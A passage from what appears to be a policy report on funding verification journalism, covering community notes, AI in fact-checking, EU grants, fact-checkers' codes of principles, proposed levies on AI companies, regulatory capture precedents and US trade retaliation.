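*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much delay weakens the effect of notes. The study tracked about 40,000 posts on X and compared those that received a note with a statistical estimate of how they would otherwise have spread. Reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, but by only 11 per cent over the whole life of the post, because most of the spreading had already happened. The 11 per cent figure is close to the 8 per cent estimated for AFP's checks on Facebook, although the methods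 and platforms differ. On this evidence, volunteers do about as well as professionals once they publish a note, but the two groups differ in how often and on which subjects they manage to publish.

Volunteers also rely on professionals. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes on X cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes on posts that belong to a wider false narrative were twice as likely to cite them. Each such note is another case of free riding, because the platform benefits from the fact-check but no longer pays for it, and the volunteer who found it is unpaid. If the professional organisations close, notes on the hardest subjects will probably get worse. The Oversight Board makes the same point about independent media in general.

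Notes still have advantages that a public funder should want to keep. They cost little, they can cover posts that no organisation has time for, and nobody can accuse a ministry of writing them. Several groups that wrote to the Board proposed combining notes with professional fact-checking. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) suggested a "fast lane" that would publish notes from certified organisations automatically or give their votes more weight. This would restore the organisations' reach, but it would not restore their income.

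### AI and the cost of a check

Of the 137 organisations that answered the IFCN survey, 53.3 per cent had built AI tools into their work by 2025, and 5.1 per cent did not use AI, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. Research was the most common use, at 77.4 per cent, followed by translation at 55.5 per cent. Nearly half named high costs as an obstacle. The survey did not measure how much time the tools save, and no organisation appears to have published its cost per check before and after adopting them.

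As with investigations, AI probably saves only part of the cost. If finding claims and searching for evidence takes two-fifths of the work on a £700 check, and AI halves that part, the cost falls to £560 and the same budget pays for 25 per cent more checks. The rest of the work remains, including calling the person who made the claim, deciding on a rating and answering complaints. AI also produces more to check. Full Fact suspected AI was involved in four of the claims it checked in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. In IFCN's survey, 49.6 per cent of respondents called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge.

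A chatbot can also answer the user directly, for a tiny fraction of £700. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied people on X who asked the AI accounts of Grok and Perplexity to check posts. On a sample of 100 posts that professionals had also checked, Grok's public account agreed with the professionals 54.5 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API did about as well as the professionals. Models have improved a great deal since then.

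Paying people to check simple claims is wasteful when a chatbot can look them up. There is a stronger case for paying them to check claims whose answers aren't online yet, and claims about the chatbots themselves. AI companies are unlikely to fund this work, since only four of the 137 organisations surveyed (2.9 per cent) had a formal agreement with one.

### Public money from the European Union

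The largest public replacement so far comes from the European Commission, which opened a €5 million call for a European network of fact-checkers in April 2025 (European Commission, *Commission Launches €5 Million Call to Strengthen European Fact-Checking Network*, 2025). EFCSN and seven partners won the money. The project lasts 30 months and will pass on more than 60 per cent to fact-checking organisations, according to EFCSN (2026). It will pay for protection against lawsuits and physical attacks, cooperation in crises, a shared database of checks, and a fund to keep organisations going in every EU country and official language.

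Sixty per cent of €5 million over two and a half years is only €1.2 million a year, roughly what Meta pays three organisations the size of Full Fact in total. If 50 organisations shared it equally, each would get €24,000 a year, which might cover half a reporter's salary. The EU has also used its disinformation code to ask platforms to give fact-checkers transparent funding and use their findings (Bleyer-Simon, 2025, *Fact-Checking as a Policy Focus in the EU*). But the code is voluntary and does not specify how much platforms should pay.

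Public funding of fact-checkers provokes sharper objections than subsidies for reporters, because fact-checkers publish ratings of named politicians' statements. Where Meta's programme applies, a rating can also reduce how many people see a post, so critics can call government-funded ratings censorship. In May 2025, three members of the European Parliament from the right-wing ECR group asked the Commission about the risks of funding "often left-leaning" fact-checkers (Timgren, Weimers and Erixon (2025), in *Risks relating to multi-million EU funding*). Concern about this funding isn't limited to opponents of fact-checking. *The democratic news ecosystem needs adequate funding*, by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that studies disinformation, argues that money directly from the executive makes fact-checkers easy to attack, because they must also scrutinise EU institutions. It proposes an independent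 endowment instead.

The existing design partly meets the objection. The Commission can't choose which claims are checked or alter a verdict, and EFCSN, not the Commission, tests its members' independence. But the Commission can influence which subjects fact-checkers cover. In its call, it asked them to work "hand-in-hand" with the European Democracy Shield, its programme against foreign interference, according to the text reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants. In September 2026 EFCSN joined a platform that supports a new EU centre for democratic resilience, which is writing plans against foreign manipulation (The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026)). An organisation that depends on such work for income has good reason to check Russian claims and less reason to check a commissioner's claim about how well the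 EU enforces its AI law. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the effect would be similar to the way Meta's payments drew fact-checkers towards viral posts.

Mixing public and platform money can raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The European Digital Media Observatory has received almost €8 million from the EU and also advises a media fund that got €25 million from Google. Geese (2025) asked the Commission about this in *Conflict of interest of the European Digital Media Observatory*. The EU money may also not last. The grant ends around the time the next seven-year budget begins, and civil society groups warned in October that talks on that budget threaten the planned programme for media and civil society (EUalive's *Civil society groups urge EU leaders to protect AgoraEU funding* (2026)).

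### Codes of principles

Fact-checkers' main safeguard against influence from all these funders is a code of principles. IFCN's code commits members to non-partisanship, open and honest corrections, and transparency about their sources, methods, funding and organisation. Outside assessors examine each applicant, which pays a fee towards the cost. The code bars organisations if a state, party or politician controls their editorial work, but it allows state funding (IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*). EFCSN has a similar code and reassesses its members every two years.

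Assessors can use a code of this kind to identify organisations that hide their owners, check only one party or refuse to correct mistakes. They are much less able to detect self-censorship, because they read only what an organisation has published. Disclosure lets readers know that Meta supplies most of a fact-checker's income, but it doesn't make the fact-checker less dependent on Meta's contract. The code requires independence from states and parties but doesn't limit how much a single company may contribute.

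The assessors' employer has interests too. Meta required its partners to hold certification from IFCN or, in Europe, EFCSN, so the codes controlled access to the industry's biggest contract, and Google financed IFCN's grant fund. Poynter, which runs IFCN, also owns PolitiFact, which IFCN certifies. Outside assessors reduce this conflict, but a regulator designing a public scheme would probably not let one institution both certify fact-checkers and own one.

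Financial transparency can also expose fact-checkers to attack. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) reports that in October 2026 several Albanian media outlets used the accounts that the fact-checker Faktoje publishes voluntarily to question its independence. Faktoje linked the attacks to its work for Meta and to its checks of false claims about protesters. EFCSN is defending a member, and it is legitimate to ask who funds a fact-checker. But EFCSN also reports similar campaigns across Europe, by people who rarely disclose their own funders. In IFCN's survey, 29.2 per cent of 137 organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities in 2025, and 20.4 per cent faced legal action over their work.

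## Levies on AI companies

AI companies voluntarily fund very little fact-checking. A levy is a compulsory payment by a defined group of companies, reserved for a stated purpose, so an AI company could not stop paying after an unwelcome story. As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a levy that moves money from AI companies to newsrooms. Most plans are still proposals or ideas. New York has enacted one, but its charge funds a regulator.

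### Open Future's information fund

The broadest plan comes from Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge. Its paper *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would support authors and publishers, public service media, libraries and museums, open content platforms, and AI systems run in the public interest. No government has adopted the idea.

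Paul Keller wants to look beyond authors and publishers because AI models learned from the whole open web, including government data, publicly funded research and decades of ordinary people's posts. In a follow-up essay, *Who pays for the commons* (Bot Populi), he argues that a scheme confined to copyright would leave out most of the people whose work made the models possible.

Under Keller's plan, a company would owe nothing for training a model or releasing it openly, but would start paying when it sold a service built on the model. At the training stage, nobody knows what the model will earn, and tracing its abilities to particular works is nearly impossible. Once the service is on sale, its revenue can be measured. This timing also exempts academic research and open-source development. Keller would leave licensing in place for systems that look up news pages before they answer, so publishers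 would still have to negotiate over AI answers that reduce visits to their sites.

The weakness of this plan for verification is that newsrooms would share the fund with libraries, online encyclopaedias and publicly run AI. Keller concedes that levy revenue alone could not pay for publicly run AI. Buying computing power could use up a modest fund entirely. He doesn't name fact-checking organisations among the recipients, although his broad category of information producers could include them.

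Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, also called for a levy in March 2026, though his company would likely have to pay it. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, he proposed a revenue-based charge on every commercial provider of AI models in Europe. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, AI companies would be protected from liability for training on publicly available online material. A newsroom would give up a possible lawsuit for a chance of a grant, which is a poor trade unless the law guarantees it a share of the fund.

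### Payment for what AI systems generate

Germany's government wants AI companies to pay when their systems produce text, music or video that competes with human work. The news agency dpa reported the plan on 27 November 2026, based on the government's response to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The government has not published the document, so the details come from press accounts such as *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026).

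Most disputes over AI and copyright have concerned training. An author who sues has to show that a company trained a model on her work, usually by finding something recognisable in the output. A court may also apply foreign law. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, pointed to the music rights society GEMA's case against the AI music company Suno, in which a Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. The German plan tries to avoid both problems by charging AI companies for generation inside the EU, whether or not anyone can recognise a particular work.

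Providers would pay collecting societies, which license works for many authors and publishers and divide the fees among them. Only rights holders who let AI companies train on their work for free would get a share. Those who refuse could still negotiate their own licences. The government says it wants rights holders to receive "a fair share of the value created" (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). It also warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get in Europe.

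A national newspaper with an AI licensing contract would probably refuse and keep its contract, while a regional paper that no AI company has approached would probably accept. AI companies could then keep choosing which large newsrooms to pay, while smaller ones got money that no single company controlled.

The collecting societies have an interest in the plan, because they would deduct their administrative costs from a large new source of income. This helps to explain why the plan sends the money through them, though it doesn't make the plan wrong. Robert Staats, a director of the writers' society VG Wort, outlined a similar right in November 2025, stressing that this was his personal view. GEMA (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the law must cover AI output as well as training.

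Other governments are working on payments that also start from copyright. In December 2025, a working paper from India's industry ministry proposed a compulsory payment to registered rights holders, linked to AI companies' revenue. Switzerland plans a right to payment and a duty to obtain licences, according to Steiger's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). A British academic proposal, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), combines a compulsory licence for training with a levy, which it describes as a "maintenance budget for governability".

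### What the European Parliament asked for

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to consider requiring AI providers that "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue" from the press to compensate news outlets. Payments would have to be fair, proportionate and non-discriminatory, with particular attention to local and regional media.

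The word "demonstrably" could determine which publishers get compensation. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed how much AI Overviews reduce clicks on average, but a local newspaper could not use it to prove its own loss. The newspaper would need to know how many visitors it would have had without AI answers, and Google holds most of the relevant data. A compensation scheme would be much easier to run if the law accepted average losses for a whole class of publishers.

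Members also wanted publishers and journalists to have the right to refuse the use of their work in live AI answers, and they supported voluntary collective licences for each sector. They asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past use. They opposed letting AI companies buy a global training licence for a flat-rate payment, an arrangement close to the one Mensch proposed later the same month. That objection might not apply to the German plan, because authors could refuse, but the plan's opponents will probably raise it.

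The European Commission committed to much less in its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. It promised to examine whether press publishers' existing right to charge for online use has brought them adequate payment, to assess whether current law can limit the harm when AI systems retrieve and summarise articles, and to consider measures to make licensing easier. It noted that the EU's Court of Justice was due to rule on press publishers' rights against AI services. It did not take up compensation for lost traffic or mention a levy.

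Fourteen EU countries have since joined a German initiative urging the Commission to propose a law quickly. In its work programme, the Commission has scheduled a package that touches on copyright for the second quarter of 2027. Negotiations with the Parliament and member states would follow.

### Digital taxes that reach AI only in part

Germany is also considering a *Digitalabgabe*, a charge on large online platforms that use media content. The governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to examine it. In December 2025 the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the sixteen states, asked the federal government for a bill. The Bundesrat proposed charging only platforms and search engines with very large audiences, with the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users as a guide. The money would go mainly to local and regional media.

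Under that definition, a chatbot's operator would pay only if the law treated the chatbot as a search engine or platform, and Australia has already excluded stand-alone chatbots from its charge. A separate AI tax is not close either. In late November, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called one a long-term option, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

At EU level, member states revived a digital tax during talks on the next long-term budget. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026) reports a proposed rate of 3 per cent on income from online advertising, online marketplaces and intermediaries, and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with at least €750 million in revenue worldwide and €50 million in the EU. The tax is supposed to bring in €5 billion a year, which implies about €167 billion of taxable income. Chancellor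 Friedrich Merz left the budget summit early on 27 November, and it ended without a deal.

This tax would exclude much of what AI companies sell. It would cover advertising inside a chatbot, but not subscriptions or businesses' payments for access to a model, unless lawmakers widened the tax base. The revenue would also go into the EU's general budget, with none reserved for journalism.

Austria has reserved part of such a tax for the media. Revenue from its digital advertising tax, in force since 2020, had reached €124 million by 2024, compared with an original estimate of €20 million, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Time for a new approach*. The media still get €20 million, or about 16 per cent. A fixed sum protects newsrooms if advertising falls, but in Austria the treasury has kept all the growth.

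### New York's fee for its regulator

New York has gone further than any of these plans, though for a different purpose. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that create an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of the most powerful models. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must pay a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the American law firm DWT.

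A company is a large developer if it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The office can recover unpaid shares of its costs and fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $2 million.

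None of this money goes to newsrooms, although some of the office's work could help reporters. The office will publish a list of large developers, and developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. But developers will send their assessments of internal risks to the office in confidence, and its yearly report on safety incidents will be anonymised and aggregated, so reporters will still need a source to learn which company had an accident.

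New York's law may not survive in its current form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT expects this one to be a prime target.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information fund (Open Future) | Idea | Sellers of commercial AI services | Information producers, libraries, public media, public AI |
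| Payment for AI output (Germany) | Government proposal to the EU | Providers of generative AI | Rights holders who allow free training |
| Platform charge (Germany) | Under review | Very large platforms and search engines | Mainly local and regional media |
| Digital tax (EU) | Proposal in budget talks | Companies with €750 million in revenue, €50 million of it in the EU | The EU budget |
| Regulator's fee (New York) | Law from January 2027 | Large developers of powerful models | The state's AI office |

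### Why a copyright payment rewards volume

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. When Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for chatbots, any other outlet could report the same facts in its own words and own the copyright in its version. Payments to rights holders would therefore go to those outlets as well as to Reuters, even though only Reuters had paid to obtain the document.

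The German plan would not require anyone to identify which works influenced an answer, so collecting societies would need another way to divide the money. They would probably choose something they can count. VG Wort already does roughly this for online texts, paying a flat sum for each text that reaches a minimum length and number of visits.

Suppose a collecting society pays €20 for each eligible text. A newsroom that spends €100,000 on an investigation and publishes ten articles gets €200, while a website that publishes 1,000 rewritten press releases gets €20,000. Paying by length or number of readers would change these amounts but still wouldn't reward the newsroom for its months of checking.

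Some of the most useful checking also produces no text. An editor who stops a false story from being published has no work to register, and neither does a reporter who spends three months establishing that a rumour about an AI company is untrue. Fact-checking organisations could register their published verdicts like any other articles, but they would earn nothing extra for rating a post, correcting a database or answering a platform's complaint.

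Canada's payments per hour worked are better for slow reporting, but they don't favour verification over other journalism. Funding verification in particular would require a panel to judge applications, with the risks of favouritism that New Zealand's fund faced.

### What a levy would raise

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, *Fortune* reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. One per cent of that is $500 million, close to the $535 million that Congress gave the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in its last full year.

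A country can tax only its own share of a company's sales. If 5 per cent of OpenAI's sales fall in one country, it can tax $2.5 billion of them, and a 1 per cent levy raises $25 million. Raising the whole $500 million there would take a 20 per cent levy. Even with levies on other AI companies, a small country acting alone would raise enough for a useful journalism fund but far too little for a second public broadcaster.

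Still, $25 million could matter a lot if the fund concentrated it. It would pay for 250 reporters and fact-checkers at $100,000 each, or about 115 investigations at the cost of the *News and Observer*'s probation series. Divided equally among 5,000 journalists, it would come to $5,000 each, which would help newsrooms pay their bills but probably wouldn't create many new jobs.

These sums depend on how the law defines revenue. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so it is higher than what a growing company actually earned over the past year. A developer that sells through a cloud company may report the customer's whole payment or only the part it keeps, and it would owe less if the law allowed the smaller figure. The cloud company might owe the levy on the rest, but only if the law covered resellers.

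A levy on AI revenue is harder to apply when companies bundle AI with other products. OpenAI sells AI and little else, so its taxable revenue is easy to identify. Google puts AI answers into a free search engine, and Microsoft sells AI as part of office software. If a package costs $30 a month, the seller has an incentive to attribute as little of that as possible to AI. The levy would therefore fall most heavily on specialist companies, including European ones such as Mistral. Taxing all digital revenue avoids the need to separate out AI revenue, but most of the revenue taxed would then have little to do with AI.

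Thresholds cause smaller distortions that legislators can fix. With a 1 per cent levy and a $500 million threshold, a company with $499 million in revenue would owe nothing, while one with $500 million would owe $5 million. Charging the levy only on revenue above the threshold removes that jump. BVDW, a German association of digital companies, would prefer internationally coordinated taxes on profit. Its *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026) argues that charges on revenue hurt growing companies with low margins. That is a fair point about start-ups, but a threshold would exempt most of them. Many large AI companies also spend so heavily that a profit-based levy would raise little from them.

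### Who can receive the money under German law

Germany's constitution limits how the government could tax AI companies to fund reporters. *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (2025), a paper by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the federal government may reserve a tax for a particular purpose, but only if the tax fits one of the types listed in the constitution. Otherwise it can impose a special levy, which the Bundesrat prefers.

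The Federal Constitutional Court allows a special levy only if the payers form a distinct group with a particular responsibility for the task and the money benefits that group. It has relaxed the last condition, so the benefit can be indirect and the public may gain as well. BVDW doubts that a platform charge for the media would meet these conditions.

AI companies would arguably benefit from levies. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung*, a German academic article, points out that models need a continuing supply of new human work, partly to reflect recent events.

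But that argument supports some kinds of reporting better than others. AI companies benefit from accurate local news, election results and court reports, but they see much less benefit in an investigation of their safety tests. If a fund had to show that its grants benefited the companies paying the levy, it would have a legal reason to favor the first kind of reporting. The law should therefore define the benefit as a healthy supply of news in general, so that the fund doesn't have to show how each grant helps those companies.

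The constitution also leaves culture and broadcasting mostly to the states. According to the research service, a federal levy is easier to defend constitutionally when it concerns the media as an industry than when it shapes what they publish. A federal scheme that funded only investigative reporting would be more open to legal challenge than one that paid for journalists' working hours.

The Bundesrat wants existing bodies such as the state media authorities to distribute the money, at a distance from government. The authorities have experienced staff and an income from the household charge, but they also license private broadcasters and can act against online media that neglect journalistic standards. The same body would therefore supervise and fund a publisher, which could make the publisher cautious even if no official ever took advantage of this. A separate board that distributed the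 money by a published formula would cost more to run but avoid that problem.

### Whether payers gain influence

Other industries have paid compulsory charges for decades, and companies have in various ways gained influence over some of the bodies they fund.

Canadian cable and satellite companies must contribute to Canadian television programmes. In the winter of 2006–07 two of them, Shaw and Vidéotron, stopped their monthly payments to the Canadian Television Fund because they disliked how it spent the money. They resumed within weeks, but the government later replaced the fund with the Canada Media Fund and let the cable and satellite companies nominate five of its seven directors. Reform was justified, because the old board had a conflict of interest: it included broadcasters that received money from the fund. But the dispute left the cable and satellite companies with far more power.

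American egg producers pay a compulsory charge to the American Egg Board, whose members the agriculture secretary appoints from the industry's nominees. Emails released in 2015 showed the board's staff working against a start-up that sold egg-free mayonnaise, and the agriculture department later found some of that conduct inappropriate. When payers help choose the board, they can use everyone's money against a competitor or a critic. Under an AI levy, companies should not sit on the body that makes the grants.

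Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, which now cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing medicines. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed some of the data, and quicker reviews also got useful drugs to patients sooner. Still, the finding is good evidence that companies that fund a regulator can influence it through the conditions of renewal, without bribes or threats.

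Studies of bank supervision are closer to New York's case. Finance economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found that American bank regulators were more lenient with banks that paid them higher fees. The regulators stood to lose that income if a bank moved to another supervisor. New York's office has some protection because developers jointly fund a set budget, so if one leaves the state, the others have to cover its share. But only a few developers will pay, and each can lobby the legislature over the amount charged.

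Newsrooms, unlike regulators, would have no power over the companies. Their income would depend on the industry's growth, but that would give editors little reason to soften a story. If the $25 million fund were shared among 5,000 journalists, a newsroom employing ten of them would receive $50,000. If its reporting reduced OpenAI's sales in the country by a tenth, the fund would lose $2.5 million and the newsroom $5,000. If the $50,000 came from a licensing deal with OpenAI instead, the company could decline to renew it and the newsroom would lose the full amount.

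Publishers' associations might behave differently, because they would care about the whole fund. There is a precedent in the 1998 American tobacco settlement, which gave states yearly payments that depended on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. More than 30 states and territories, which had sued the tobacco companies a few years earlier, asked the court to lower the bond because they feared for their payments.

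New York's method of charging would reduce this risk if legislators applied it to journalism. Parliament could set the fund at $25 million and divide the bill among AI companies according to their sales. A fall in those sales would change each company's share but not newsrooms' income.

Companies would still lobby whenever the law came up for renewal. A levy without an expiry date would give them fewer chances to lobby, though the German constitution requires legislators to review a special levy at reasonable intervals. The review could at least be scheduled separately from the budget, and an independent body could publish its findings before the companies made their case.

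### Passing the cost to users

BVDW warns that platforms would pass the cost of a digital levy on to advertisers, especially small firms and start-ups. Its paper gives no figures, but Google has passed on similar taxes. From November 2020 it added 5 per cent to bills for advertisements shown in Austria and 2 per cent in Britain, matching the two countries' tax rates.

The amounts would be small for AI. A 1 per cent levy passed on in full would add 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. A shop that spent €10,000 a year on online advertising would pay another €300 under the EU's 3 per cent tax. People who use free chatbots would pay nothing directly, although companies might respond with more advertising or tighter limits on free use. If users bear the cost, the levy works like a small licence fee for using AI. That is defensible, since they rely on the reporting behind the answers, but politicians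 who promise that only large technology companies will pay are probably wrong.

### American trade retaliation

Most of the companies that would pay a levy are American, and the United States treats such charges as discrimination. After France introduced a digital tax in 2019, the American trade office announced duties of 25 per cent on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics. The duties would have cost about $325 million a year, an amount that took into account the tax's cost to American companies. Washington suspended the duties before they took effect, and France kept its tax.

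Retaliation on that scale would make a national AI levy roughly break even for the economy as a whole. Newsrooms would gain the $25 million raised by the levy, while exporters would face about $25 million in duties. President Trump, however, has threatened disproportionate retaliation. He broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025 over its digital tax, and Ottawa withdrew the tax within days. PBS has reported that he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on European imports if countries tax digital services. A finance minister would be unlikely to risk such retaliation for $25 million.

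Countries have better odds if they act together, because the EU can retaliate and a single exporting country is easier to isolate. Siegfried Mureșan, one of the European Parliament's budget negotiators, told Politico that American trade threats had become less likely after the midterm elections, Rudl reports. He may be right about the political mood, but the president can impose duties under existing trade law after an investigation, without a vote in Congress.

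Legislators could also weaken the accusation of discrimination by making their own companies pay. Mensch's proposal would cover Mistral as well as OpenAI and Google. Including European companies requires a low threshold, which conflicts with the wish to protect European start-ups, and BVDW already objects that European companies would eventually have to pay. A threshold that only American and Chinese companies meet would be popular at home but hard to defend in a trade dispute. New York avoids this problem because a state charging developers for the supervision it carries out is a domestic matter.
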